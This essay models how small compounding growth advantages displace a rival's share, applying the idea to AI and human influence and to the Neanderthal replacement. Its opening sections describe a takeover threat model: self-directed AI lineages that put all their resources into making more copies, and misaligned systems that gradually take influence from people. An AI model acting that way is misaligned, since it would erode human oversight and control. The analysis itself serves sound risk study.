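# How small persistent capability advantages could displace human influence

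## The argument and its premises

Small differences in growth compound. When two parties depend on the same limited supply of something, such as land, customers or money, and one grows slightly faster than the other for long enough, it ends up with nearly all of that supply. Biologists use this reasoning to explain why one species replaces another, and economists use a version of it to explain why fortunes concentrate. The same reasoning raises a concern about artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems, or the people who direct them, keep gaining resources slightly faster than everyone else, most people could end up with very little say over the economy and politics, even without an attack or a sudden takeover.

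For example, two groups might start with 1,000 members each, with one growing by 2% per period and the other by 3%. The faster group's growth advantage is the difference between the two rates, which here is one percentage point per period.

| Periods elapsed | Slower group | Faster group | Slower group's share | Faster group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1,219 | 1,344 | 48% | 52% |
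| 100 | 7,245 | 19,219 | 27% | 73% |
| 500 | about 20 million | about 2.6 billion | 0.8% | 99.2% |

After 10 periods, an observer could easily miss the change. After 100, the faster group has almost three quarters of the total, and after 500 the slower group has less than 1%. How many years this takes depends on the length of a period, so a 1% growth advantage means little unless the period is specified. Five hundred periods last 12,500 years if each is a human generation of 25 years, but less than 42 years if each is a month.

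A party's share is its fraction of a total, such as population, wealth, income or decisions. Displacement is the fall of a party's share towards zero, whether or not its absolute numbers or wealth fall. Human influence is the extent to which human choices determine economic and political outcomes. Shoppers, voters, judges and shareholders each exercise a little of it. Handing a task to a machine does not by itself reduce human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

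### Losing share, losing wealth and dying out

The only harm to the slower group in the table is displacement, since it ends up about 20,000 times larger than it began. With AI, people could likewise grow richer every year while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this relative disempowerment.

Losing in absolute terms also requires a limit on the total. The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, illustrated this with a hypothetical savings bank that pays one depositor 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever the two accounts together reach two million dollars, the bank seizes one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to his balance. The seizure doesn't change their shares, but it keeps the total from ever passing two million. As the share of the depositor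 earning 2% shrinks, his balance therefore eventually falls to nothing.

The process is slow by human standards, though Hardin, who was thinking in geological time, considered it rapid. If the two depositors start with equal sums and interest is paid yearly, the favoured one needs about 47,000 years to hold 99% of the money, and the other is down to one penny after roughly 190,000 years.

The last penny matters because Hardin assumes that nobody can divide it. Without a smallest unit, a share can shrink forever and never reach zero. Living populations do have a smallest unit, and they usually die out well before they reach it, since one bad winter can kill a handful of survivors. Even so, extinction is a much stronger claim than displacement and needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the two as separate endpoints. They define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of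 both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, which is compatible with survival and even with prosperity. To argue for extinction, one must also explain why scattered populations living in very different circumstances would all fail to adapt, and the table offers no such explanation.

### Who the rival is

The faster party could be an AI-augmented actor, meaning a person, firm or state that directs AI to do more than it otherwise could, or it could be AI systems acting for themselves.

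When the actors who pull ahead are people using AI, they displace other people. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers the case where the actor is a state. It starts from the possibility that growth speeds up once AI can do both mental and physical work, because a country can then turn output into more labour and labour into more output. In the simplest version, with no trade and no copying between countries, bigger economies grow faster, and the leader eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output. It does this without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Humans still run the world economy, but fewer of them do, because everyone outside the leading country has lost nearly all their share.

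AI systems acting for themselves would take influence away from humans altogether. A system can act for itself in this sense without having ambitions. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) distinguish aligned from self-directed systems by how they use their resources. An aligned copy of an AI system spends some of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends all of them on making more copies. They apply this distinction to lineages, which are groups of AI systems that share a heritable design, such as one model family and its successors. Lineages multiply as people deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common, whether or not any system intends it.

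*Gradual Disempowerment* covers two kinds of displacement, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. In the first, most citizens lose power to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. In the second, those people lose power too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, accepts that the first could happen, because states have less reason to look after citizens once their labour has no economic value. It finds little argument that the second would follow unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims the people in charge of them do not share.

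In practice, this distinction may be unclear. An executive who approves whatever an AI system proposes is formally an AI-augmented actor, but still has influence only if a different choice would change the outcome, and an ownership register does not record that.

### The five premises

For either kind of rival, the argument that people will lose their influence rests on five premises.

1. Some party has a growth advantage over unaided humans. This is false if neither AI systems nor the people who use them add to their holdings any faster than people without AI do.
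2. The advantage persists. This is false if the slower parties copy whatever produced it, or if it fades for some other reason, before shares have moved very far.
3. The faster party reinvests its gains or passes them on to its successors. This is false if the gains get consumed, taxed away or lost, so that each period starts from the same base as the one before.
4. What the faster party gains is rival, meaning that when one side holds a thing the other side cannot, so one side's share is the other's loss. This is false if the faster party grows by using things that people neither need nor would otherwise have had.
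5. Influence follows share. This is false if laws, votes or other arrangements leave decisions with people however little of the total they hold.

The first premise requires a difference in growth rates, not just fast growth. Forethought's essay gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same rate, however fast, the American economy will still be eight times the size of the British one in a century. Hardin thought some difference was guaranteed because no two processes in the real world are precisely equal, which he called the axiom of inequality. The axiom implies that someone is growing faster, but not who or by how much.

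Persistence and reinvestment turn a small edge into a large one. If the slower group in the table had worked out its rival's secret after ten periods and matched its growth from then on, the split would have stayed at 52 to 48. Copying is the objection that Forethought's essay takes most seriously, since laggards can often adopt with little effort what the leader worked hard to discover. Similarly, if two shopkeepers earned $101 and $100 a year and spent it all, their incomes would still be 101 to 100 after 500 years, because nothing would carry over from one year to the next.

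Advantages can carry over when organisms inherit traits, a new AI model keeps the design of its predecessor, or investors save. Greater wealth can also help investors widen their lead. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* recounts the economist Thomas Piketty's observation that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, partly because the rich save more of their income but mostly because they earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns, and returns rose with endowment size.

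These first three premises are enough to produce displacement, but they don't show that it harms anyone. If there is room for everyone, the 20 million members of the slower group can live well alongside 2.6 billion others. The fourth premise is that there isn't enough room. Hardin included this in his principle from the start. The population that multiplies "even the least bit faster" will drive out the other only if both occupy the same territory and live in the same way. He also thought the principle held in economics, where unrestrained competition ends with a single winner, and he saw preventing that outcome as the purpose of antimonopoly laws.

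The fifth premise has no counterpart in ecology, because flour beetles have no political institutions. Suppose the two groups in the table share a parliament. If every member has one vote, the faster group controls nearly three quarters of the votes after 100 periods and practically all of them after 500. If a constitution gives each group half the seats, the slower group still has half the votes when it makes up less than 1% of the population. Whether the future relation between people and AI looks more like the first case or the second depends on institutions and can't be worked out from growth rates.

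The conclusion needs all five premises, so denying any one of them blocks it. But what happens to people depends on which premise is false. If the persistence premise is false, people keep a good part of their share. If the rivalry premise is false, they may lose nearly all of their share and hardly notice in their daily lives. And if influence does not follow share, people could own almost nothing and still be in charge.

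### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than computers. In June 1863, the New Zealand newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler proposed that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants. In his account, people built more of the machines that served them well, so usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays for living things. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that machines would one day hold the real supremacy over the world.

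Butler did not expect people to suffer under the machines. They would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off domesticated than in their present wild state. Machines would need people to build, feed, repair and recycle them, so he thought it reasonable to suppose that they would treat people kindly. People would be displaced without being worse off in absolute terms, but Butler saw that this depended on machines needing people to reproduce. That need would end if machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which he thought very remote, although he noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery. He still opposed the prospect, and his letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

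In *Artificial Life*, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991) predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms, made of silicon or carbon, that could reproduce and evolve. They believed that economic incentives made this unavoidable, and they pointed to the factories that produced Macintosh computers, where machines built machines with almost no human help.

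They expected a partnership at first that would benefit both sides. People would modify the designs of artificial organisms for commercial purposes, much as carmakers revise the blueprints of cars. Later the organisms would be able to modify their own designs. Evolution would then speed up enormously, because an improvement could go straight into the next generation instead of depending on a chance mutation. Economic and political pressure would drive the organisms' development until they matched or surpassed humans in complexity and ability to process information, when they might compete with humans.

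Military artificial life frightened Farmer and Belin most. Self-reproducing war machines, once in place, might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone agreed to do it. But Farmer and Belin did not draw Butler's conclusion. They thought artificial life might also turn out to be humanity's most beautiful creation, and that people should try to influence the outcome at the start, because they would shape the first artificial organisms and their innate drives.

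## How a constant advantage changes shares over time

If one party keeps a constant growth advantage and reinvests its gains, a short formula gives both parties' shares at any later date. Its only inputs are the starting shares, the size of the advantage and the number of periods.

### The basic law

Suppose the faster-growing party holds A units of something and the slower-growing party holds B. Each period, A grows by a factor of e^a and B by a factor of e^b, where e is about 2.718 and a and b are the growth rates. Rates in this form can be added across periods, and they are close to the ordinary percentages when growth is small. A rise of 3% per period becomes a rate of 2.96%, and a rise of 2% becomes 1.98%.

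The odds are A divided by B. Over one period they grow by a factor of e^a / e^b, which equals e^(a − b). The difference a − b is the growth advantage, s, so after t periods:

odds = starting odds × e^(s × t)

Whatever raises or lowers both growth rates equally, such as a boom, cancels out.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds = starting log-odds + s × t

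The log-odds therefore rise by s every period for as long as the advantage stays constant. The faster group's share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. In the earlier example of two groups growing by 2% and 3%, s is 0.976% per period. After 500 periods, the log-odds have risen from 0 to 4.88, so the odds are about 131 to 1 and the faster group's share is 99.2%.

When the log-odds of a share rise in a straight line, the share itself follows an S-shaped curve. In each period it rises by roughly advantage × share × (1 − share), which is tiny when the share is near 0% or 100% and largest at 50%. With an advantage of 1% per period, a party with 1% of the total gains about a hundredth of a percentage point per period. At 50%, the same advantage adds a quarter of a point, 25 times as much.

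The table gives the number of periods each stage takes.

| Growth advantage per period | 1% to 10% | 10% to 50% | 1% to 50% in all | 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 480 | 439 | 919 | 919 |
| 1% | 240 | 220 | 460 | 460 |
| 2% | 120 | 110 | 230 | 230 |
| 5% | 48 | 44 | 92 | 92 |
| 10% | 24 | 22 | 46 | 46 |

Doubling the advantage halves the time needed to reach a given share. Because the curve is symmetrical, going from 50% to 99% takes exactly as long as going from 1% to 50%. More than half of the time between 1% and 50% is spent below 10%, where the rising party still looks marginal.

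The time a party needs to catch up grows slowly as its starting share shrinks. With a 1% advantage, a party that begins with one millionth of the total needs about 1,380 periods to reach half, only three times as long as a party that begins with one hundredth. Lo and Zhao prove a version of this for competing AI lineages in an uncertain environment, where the average time a lineage takes to overtake its rival is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage divided by its growth advantage.

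Biologists also use the law in reverse, to estimate an advantage from changing shares. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* tracks two strains of Wolbachia, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells, as they compete in cultures of fruit-fly cells. It fits a straight line to the log-odds of the two strains over time, and the slope of that line gives the advantage.

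If the line is straight, a short stretch of it is enough to project the rest. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* recommends simulating the spread of an advantageous gene for only 10 to 15 malaria generations, or two to three years, and extrapolating from there. It also recommends running the simulation when the gene is already fairly common, because chance distorts the numbers when there are few copies. Extrapolating works only if the advantage doesn't change as the gene spreads.

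The same calculation is easy to do for an economy. Suppose a group of firms goes from 10% to 12% of an industry's sales in five years. Its log-odds have risen by 0.205, or about 0.041 a year, and at that pace it will have half the industry's sales in another 49 years. This forecast could easily be wrong, because it depends almost entirely on whether the pace lasts, and five years of data can't show that it will.

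### Why the time unit matters

Over a human generation of 25 years, a growth advantage of 2% a year increases the faster party's size relative to the slower one's by a factor of e^(0.02 × 25) = e^0.5, or about 1.65. The slower party's size relative to the faster one's falls by 39%, so the same advantage can be described as 2% a year or as a relative loss of roughly 40% per generation.

A group with a 2% advantage per year would grow from a 1% share to a 50% share in 230 years. Mistaking the advantage for 2% per generation would change that forecast to about 5,700 years.

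For AI, the natural period may be much shorter than a year. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation. Each cycle lasts between three months and a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. In their example with 50, if one type of AI system reproduces 5% less than another in each cycle, its abundance relative to the other falls to 0.95^50, or about 8% of its starting value, within one human generation. Most of that change happens within a working life, so people may have less time to correct it than a 5% difference suggests.

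Reporting an advantage as a ratio also misstates it. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticised biologists for dividing one growth rate by another and calling the result relative fitness. An economy growing at 2.2% a year is growing "10% faster" than a rival growing at 2%, and so is an economy growing at 22% when its rival grows at 20%. The growth advantage is 0.2 percentage points a year in the first case and 2 points in the second, so the second economy displaces its rival ten times as fast. Chevin checked nine articles that had measured fitness in continuous time and found that six reported only ratios, so readers could not work out how quickly one type would replace the other.

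### Advantages that grow, fade or get copied

Few advantages stay constant for centuries. The law still works when s changes, because each period adds that period's s to the log-odds. The total change in log-odds is the sum of these advantages, or the area under the curve on a graph of s over time. A large advantage that lasts briefly can therefore have the same effect as a small one that lasts a long time.

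The table follows a party that starts with 10% of the total and an advantage of 5% a year.

| What happens to the advantage | Share after 50 years | Share after 200 years | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows by 2% of itself each year | 89% | over 99.9% | approaches 100% |
| It stays constant | 58% | over 99.9% | approaches 100% |
| It halves every ten years | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| It vanishes after five years | 12% | 12% | 12% |

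The essay from Forethought on one country outgrowing the world uses an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a larger economy's growth advantage widens every year. A leader might start with 60% of world output, growing at 6% a year, against a rival bloc with 40%, growing at 4%. If the two-point advantage stayed constant, the leader would need about 210 years to reach 99%. Under the equation, it reaches 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 99% after less than 17. Almost immediately afterwards, the leader's output becomes infinite. No real economy could follow the equation to that point, but it needs to hold for only a few doublings of output to change shares a great deal.

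The result also depends on what counts as one economy. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so in this model a leader with a quarter of world output would fall behind if all the other countries formed a bloc.

If an advantage of 5% a year halves every ten years, it adds at most 0.05 × 10 / 0.693, or about 0.72, to a party's log-odds, however long the process continues. That roughly doubles the party's odds, so a party that starts with 10% of the total ends up with about 19%. Half the rise in its log-odds happens in the first decade. To reach half of the total, the party would need the same starting advantage to halve every 30 years or slightly more slowly.

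Even when an advantage is fading towards zero, where shares settle depends on how it fades. Suppose it is 5% at the start, half of that after 10 years, a third after 20 and a quarter after 30. In the first decade this looks much like the previous case, but the area under its curve has no upper limit. The party's share reaches 34% after 200 years and 50% after 800, and keeps rising. How an advantage fades is hard to measure once it has become small.

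Advantages often fade because the slower party learns. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that adapt in different ways after their environment changes. In one case, every lineage keeps the behaviour it inherited, so a better-adapted lineage has a constant advantage and can take over from any starting share, however small, although this may take a very long time. In another, the worse-adapted lineage closes a fixed fraction of the gap each generation and passes on what it has learned. It survives by becoming like the better-adapted lineage, and the advantage disappears.

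A laggard that learns shrinks the leader's growth advantage faster than it closes the gap in behaviour, because in this model the growth lost to bad behaviour is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. If the laggard closes 10% of the gap each generation, the leader's advantage falls by about 19% each generation. A leader that started with 10% of the population and an advantage of 5% per generation would end up with only about 13% of the population. This assumes that the laggard learns the behaviour that produces growth and that the leader does not improve in the meantime.

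Sometimes the follower copies everything the leader does after a fixed delay of L years. If the two would otherwise be the same size, the follower's output today equals the leader's output L years ago. When both grow at rate g, the leader's output is e^(g × L) times the follower's. This ratio stays constant, so a fixed lag doesn't by itself reduce the follower's share over time.

How much a lag matters depends on how fast everyone is growing. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, puts growth in output per person in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, and defines "explosive growth" as world output rising by more than 30% a year. With 2% growth, a follower five years behind has about 10% less output than the leader and 47.5% of their combined output. With 30% growth, compounded continuously,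 the same lag leaves the leader 4.5 times larger and the follower with 18% of the combined output. If 30% is instead the total rise over each year, the leader is 3.7 times larger.

The follower's share drops during the acceleration. For five years the leader grows at 30% while the follower still grows at 2%, an advantage of 28 percentage points a year. Then the follower speeds up too, the advantage returns to zero, and the shares stop changing. If growth later slows to 2% again, the follower recovers its old share within another five years. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening even though the follower stays five years behind. At 100% a year, a five-year lag means a leader-to-follower ratio of 148 to 1.

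Knowing that laggards are "only a few years behind" is not enough to estimate their share, which depends on the growth rate multiplied by the lag. When growth is faster, the same delay in copying reduces the follower's share more. With a six-month lag at 30% growth, the follower's output is about 14% below the leader's, which is not much worse than with a five-year lag at today's rates.

### Good years and bad years

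So far we have assumed that each party's growth rate is smooth or at least predictable. Real growth rates fluctuate, and a party with higher average growth can lose share to a steadier one.

Suppose a fund gains 60% in half of all years and loses 40% in the other half. Its average annual return is 10%, but a good year followed by a bad year multiplies its money by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the fund shrinks by 4% every two years. A rival that earns 1% every year will overtake it. The rival's growth advantage is about 3% a year, even though its average return is nine points lower.

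Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the yearly growth factor, because growth multiplies from one year to the next and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A 40% loss lowers the logarithm by more than a 60% gain raises it. A total loss lowers it to minus infinity, since no later gain can reverse a fall to zero.

Lo and Zhao's comparison uses an extreme version of this. All individuals face the same environment, which takes one of two states each generation. Each state rewards a different action, and anyone who takes the wrong action leaves no offspring. Suppose one state occurs 70% of the time and the right action yields two offspring. A lineage whose members always take the action suited to the common state grows by 40% per generation on average, but it dies out the first time the other state occurs, so it has less than a 3% chance of lasting ten generations. If 70%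 of its members take that action and 30% take the other, average growth falls to 16%, but the lineage always survives and its long-run growth rate is about 8% per generation, the highest of any mix.

An advantage measured only in good years can turn out to be a disadvantage once bad years are included. A company that borrows heavily, or that hands its operations to a single AI system with no backup, may grow faster than its cautious competitors for years. Whether it displaces them depends on how often bad years come and how much it loses when they do.

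Fluctuations also make small advantages hard to see. The accumulated advantage grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated luck grows only with the square root of time. Suppose one party has an advantage of 1% a year, and luck, independent from year to year, moves the parties' relative growth by 10 percentage points in a typical year. After 25 years, there is still about a 31% chance that the party with the advantage has lost share. The chance is 16% after 100 years and takes about 400 years to fall to 2%. Decades of data might therefore fail to show a small advantage that is real and persistent. This kind of luck affects all of a party's members at once. In small populations, chance in individual births and deaths can also change shares, even when neither side has an advantage.

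### Growth under a shared ceiling

The law doesn't specify the size of the total. If both parties depend on a limited supply, their growth must eventually slow, and what happens to the growth advantage depends on how their growth slows.

The seizures in Hardin's savings bank lower both growth rates by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. In Chevin's example, by contrast, two types start out growing at 8% and 9% per period but share a ceiling of 100,000 on their combined total. As the total approaches the ceiling, both growth rates fall to zero, and so does the difference between them. If each type starts with 1,000 members, the faster one ends up with about 61% of the total and stays there.

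For the advantage to stay constant in a crowded world, the faster type also needs a higher ceiling. In Chevin's example, the ceiling would have to be about 12% higher, in proportion to the growth rate. This matters for the displacement argument because a party may grow quickly only while there are new customers to win or idle resources to use. Its fast growth during an expansion doesn't show that it would keep gaining once its rivals had to shrink to make room.

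The standard way to model crowding is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on competition between species in the 1920s and 1930s. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, write them in a form that makes the role of shared resources explicit. For parties with sizes N1 and N2, and with equal effects in both directions, the growth rates are:

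growth rate of party 1 = r1 × (1 − (N1 + a × N2) / K1)

growth rate of party 2 = r2 × (1 − (N2 + a × N1) / K2)

The variables r1 and r2 are the rates at which each party would grow if nothing crowded it. K1 and K2 are their carrying capacities, the sizes at which each would stop growing if it were alone. The variable a is the niche overlap. When a is 0, the parties use entirely different resources and don't affect each other's growth. When a is 1, each member of one party crowds the other party as much as one of its own members would. The fourth premise, that gains are rival, therefore holds to the degree that the niches overlap.

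The equations can describe more than animal populations, and *Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System* (2025) applies them to competition over income. It also makes little difference whether growth happens continuously or in steps. *Phase Plane Analysis on Time Scales for a Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* (2026) proposes a version that covers both and shows that it has the same dynamics as the classical equations.

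### When the weaker party survives

To find out whether both parties can last, imagine that party 1 has filled the world and party 2 has almost disappeared. Party 1 then has size K1 and party 2 has a size near zero, so party 2's growth rate is r2 × (1 − a × K1 / K2). If this is positive, party 2 recovers from the brink. It is positive when K1 / K2 is less than 1 / a. Swapping the two parties gives the matching condition for party 1. Both survive when:

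a < K1 / K2 < 1 / a

*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* derives the general form of this condition in the same way, by checking whether each species can invade a community where the other is already established. The rates r1 and r2 don't appear in the condition. In this model they affect how fast the populations change, while the carrying capacities and the overlap determine which species remain.

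With an overlap of 0.9, the stronger party eliminates the weaker one if its carrying capacity is more than 1 / 0.9 times as large, an edge of about 11%. With a smaller edge, both survive. Suppose party 2 has a carrying capacity of 100 and party 1 has 105. Setting both growth rates to zero and solving gives party 1 a size of 79 and party 2 a size of 29, so the weaker party settles at about 27% of the total. With an edge of 15%, the same calculation gives the weaker party a negative size, which means it dies out.

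| Stronger party's edge in carrying capacity | Weaker party's final share, overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.9 | Overlap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 41% | 0% |
| 5% | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| 10% | 43% | 5% | 0% |
| 15% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

When overlap is complete, any edge in carrying capacity, however small, eliminates the weaker party. This is Hardin's principle that "complete competitors cannot coexist." When overlap is only 0.5, the stronger party needs twice the carrying capacity to drive the other out.

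A party can survive and still lose a lot. With an edge of 5% and an overlap of 0.9, the weaker party ends up with 29 units, compared with 100 if it had no rival and 53 if its rival were equally strong. At that point its share and wealth stop falling. Under the basic law, by contrast, a constant advantage keeps pushing the slower party's share towards zero, whatever the two sides consume.

Elimination can also take a very long time. With an overlap of 0.9 and an edge of 15%, a nearly extinct party shrinks at only 3.5% of the rate at which it would grow in an empty world. If that growth rate is 2% a year, its numbers halve about every 990 years, and if it is 30%, they halve every 66 years. Faster growth for all parties doesn't change the winner here, but it makes elimination happen sooner.

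The lectures distinguish equalizing mechanisms, which make competitors more similar in strength, from stabilizing mechanisms, which reduce the overlap between them. Both help competitors coexist, but equalizing alone can't guarantee it. With complete overlap, the parties would have to match perfectly, and nothing would restore the balance after a disturbance. With less overlap, each party is limited mainly by its own numbers, so whichever becomes rare has room to recover. Hardin gives a business example of reducing overlap, in which a firm that can't win a price war sells a slightly different product. A steady transfer from the stronger party to the weaker one can also hold shares in place, without changing either strength or overlap.

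Using any of this in practice requires measuring overlap, which is difficult. Hardin admitted that his principle can't be tested on its own. If two species live together indefinitely, an ecologist who believes the principle will conclude that they must differ in some unnoticed way. To avoid arguing in a circle, one has to estimate overlap from evidence other than survival.

The lectures show how to estimate the overlap between species that eat the same foods from what each species needs and uses up. A shared resource counts for more if it is valuable and plentiful, and less if it renews itself quickly. Applied to people and AI systems, this suggests that sharing land would matter more than sharing something that producers can replace within weeks. But the calculation works neatly only under particular assumptions about supply. When resources flow in from outside at a fixed rate, the strength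 of competition depends on who is already there, so an overlap estimated today may not hold after one party becomes dominant.

Ecologists use the coexistence condition to make testable forecasts. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* estimates overlap and competitive strength for two species of fruit fly, then uses the condition to predict the temperature at which one will exclude the other. No comparable estimate is possible for people and AI systems until someone specifies which resources they share and how much of each they use.

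The carrying capacities in these examples are fixed, which is reasonable for flies in a laboratory but less so for AI systems that keep improving. If the stronger party's carrying capacity grows by 1% a year relative to the weaker party's, it will eventually pass any threshold, so partial overlap only delays the weaker party's elimination. It takes about 11 years to reach the point where the weaker party can no longer survive if the overlap is 0.9, 69 years if it is 0.5, and 230 years if it is 0.1.

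This last result assumes that the overlap stays the same as the stronger party expands, which may not be true. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If AI systems grew by capturing the rest, further growth would take almost nothing from people, and the overlap would fall as fast as their capacity rose. People's share of all energy would still shrink towards zero, but the amount they had could stay the same. If AI systems instead outbid people for farmland and electricity from existing grids, the overlap would stay high and people would lose both.

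## How large an advantage would explain the replacement of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals had lived in Europe and Asia for at least 300,000 years when modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, spread into Europe from Africa. The two groups lived off many of the same animals, so their niches overlapped. Several thousand years later, the Neanderthals were gone. If we know roughly how long the replacement took, we can use the log-odds law to estimate the growth advantage that would have produced it.

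### How long the two populations overlapped

Modern humans had reached Europe by about 45,000 years ago. *Not by demography alone* (Currie and Meneganzin, 2022) describes two early finds: a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia who lived about 45,000 years ago, and remains from Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria that are 43,000 to 46,000 years old. Neither group seems to have contributed to later European populations. Modern humans probably arrived in several waves, some of which failed.

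The date of the last Neanderthals is harder to settle, especially in Spain and Portugal. Some researchers date the last sites there to around 30,000 years ago. Others attribute those dates to contamination with modern carbon and date the youngest Neanderthal sites to 41,000 to 42,000 years ago (described in Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018, *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*). Less than 1% of a bone's original carbon-14 remains after 40,000 years, so a trace of newer carbon can make the bone look thousands of years younger. Sánchez Goñi (2020), in *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, dates the replacement in Europe to about 36,000 years ago.

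Estimates of how long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped vary. Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) gives about 5,000 years from the arrival of modern humans to the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Shultz and colleagues use 10,000 years and cite a shorter estimate of 2,600 to 5,400 years. Currie and Meneganzin say the two groups coexisted in Europe for at least 6,000 years, or up to 20,000 years if the eastern Mediterranean coast is included.

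### The advantage these dates imply

Suppose modern humans went from 1% of the combined population to 99%. The ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals then rose from 1/99 to 99, a factor of about 9,800, so its natural log rose by 9.19. Dividing 9.19 by the number of generations gives the growth advantage per generation. The table uses generations of 25 years.

| Length of the replacement | Generations | Growth advantage per generation | Growth advantage per year |
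|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 years | 104 | 8.8% | 0.35% |
| 5,000 years | 200 | 4.6% | 0.18% |
| 10,000 years | 400 | 2.3% | 0.09% |
| 12,000 years | 480 | 1.9% | 0.08% |
| 15,000 years | 600 | 1.5% | 0.06% |

Nobody living at the time could have noticed advantages of this size. According to Currie and Meneganzin, the genome of one Siberian Neanderthal suggests that this person lived in groups of no more than 60. In a group of 60, a disadvantage of 0.18% a year means one extra death, or one fewer birth, every nine years.

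The required advantage depends about as much on the choice of endpoints as on the uncertainty in the dates. If modern humans went from 10% to 90% of the population in 5,000 years, they needed an advantage of 2.2% per generation. Going from 0.1% to 99.9% in the same time would have required 6.9%. Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population, but the replacement was incomplete if measured by ancestry. People outside Africa today carry 1% to 4% Neanderthal DNA, which most experts attribute to interbreeding.

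A bigger problem is that the calculation treats Europe as one well-mixed population, but Neanderthals disappeared at different times in different regions. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* also rejects the idea that the replacement was rapid and straightforward. If the replacement took 5,000 years across the continent but only 1,000 years in any one valley, the advantage within each valley would have been about 23% per generation, five times the continental figure.

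### Small differences in death rates

*A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* (Flores, 1998) presents one of the simplest models of the replacement. Both species have the same birth rate, which falls as the land fills up, but modern humans have a slightly lower death rate. Because crowding affects both species equally, it cancels out of the comparison. The ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans therefore shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between the two death rates, as the log-odds law implies.

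Flores assumed average lifetimes of 30 to 40 years and an extinction that took 5,000 to 10,000 years. From these assumptions, Flores concluded that the death rate of modern humans was only 0.3% to 0.8% lower than that of Neanderthals.

However, Flores defined the extinction time as one divided by the difference in death rates, which is only the time it takes for the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans to fall by a factor of 2.718. If Neanderthals began as 99% of the population, they would still be 97% of it after that time, and would take 9.19 times as long to fall to 1%. For the whole fall to take 5,000 to 10,000 years, modern humans' death rates must have been about 3% to 7% lower than Neanderthals'. That difference is still modest, but it is roughly nine times larger than the one Flores reported.

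Writers on Neanderthals often cite a 1989 model by the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow for the claim that a mortality difference of about 2% could have eliminated them in about 30 generations. Whether 2% is a small difference depends on the period it covers. The table shows the log-odds law's results for three readings of the figure, assuming Neanderthals start with 99% of the population.

| Meaning of the 2% difference | Growth advantage per generation | Neanderthal share after 30 generations |
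|---|---|---|
| 2% per generation | 2% | 98% |
| 2 percentage points per five-year age class | 10% | 83% |
| 2 percentage points per year | 50% | less than 0.01% |

A difference of 2% per generation is far too small to explain extinction within 30 generations. If the two populations had started out equal, Neanderthals would still have made up 35% of the total by then. The age-class reading comes close from an equal start, leaving them with 5%, but fails if modern humans began as a small minority. The annual reading produces extinction from either starting point, but it implies a large difference in mortality. With lifetimes of 30 to 40 years, between 2.5% and 3.3% of people die each year, so two extra percentage points would raise Neanderthal mortality by 60% to 80%. Thirty generations is also only 750 years, far shorter than the overlap estimates above. The figure is therefore weak evidence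 that a 2% disadvantage per generation would have driven the Neanderthals extinct quickly.

### A decline with no rival present

While Flores and Zubrow compared two populations, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, modelled only Neanderthals to find how small a drop in births could have led to their extinction. They simulated females in three regional groups, with some movement between them. Survival and fertility depended on age, varied randomly from year to year, and had averages based on hunter-gatherers and great apes. The simulation began with 35,000 females, half of a published maximum for the whole Neanderthal population.

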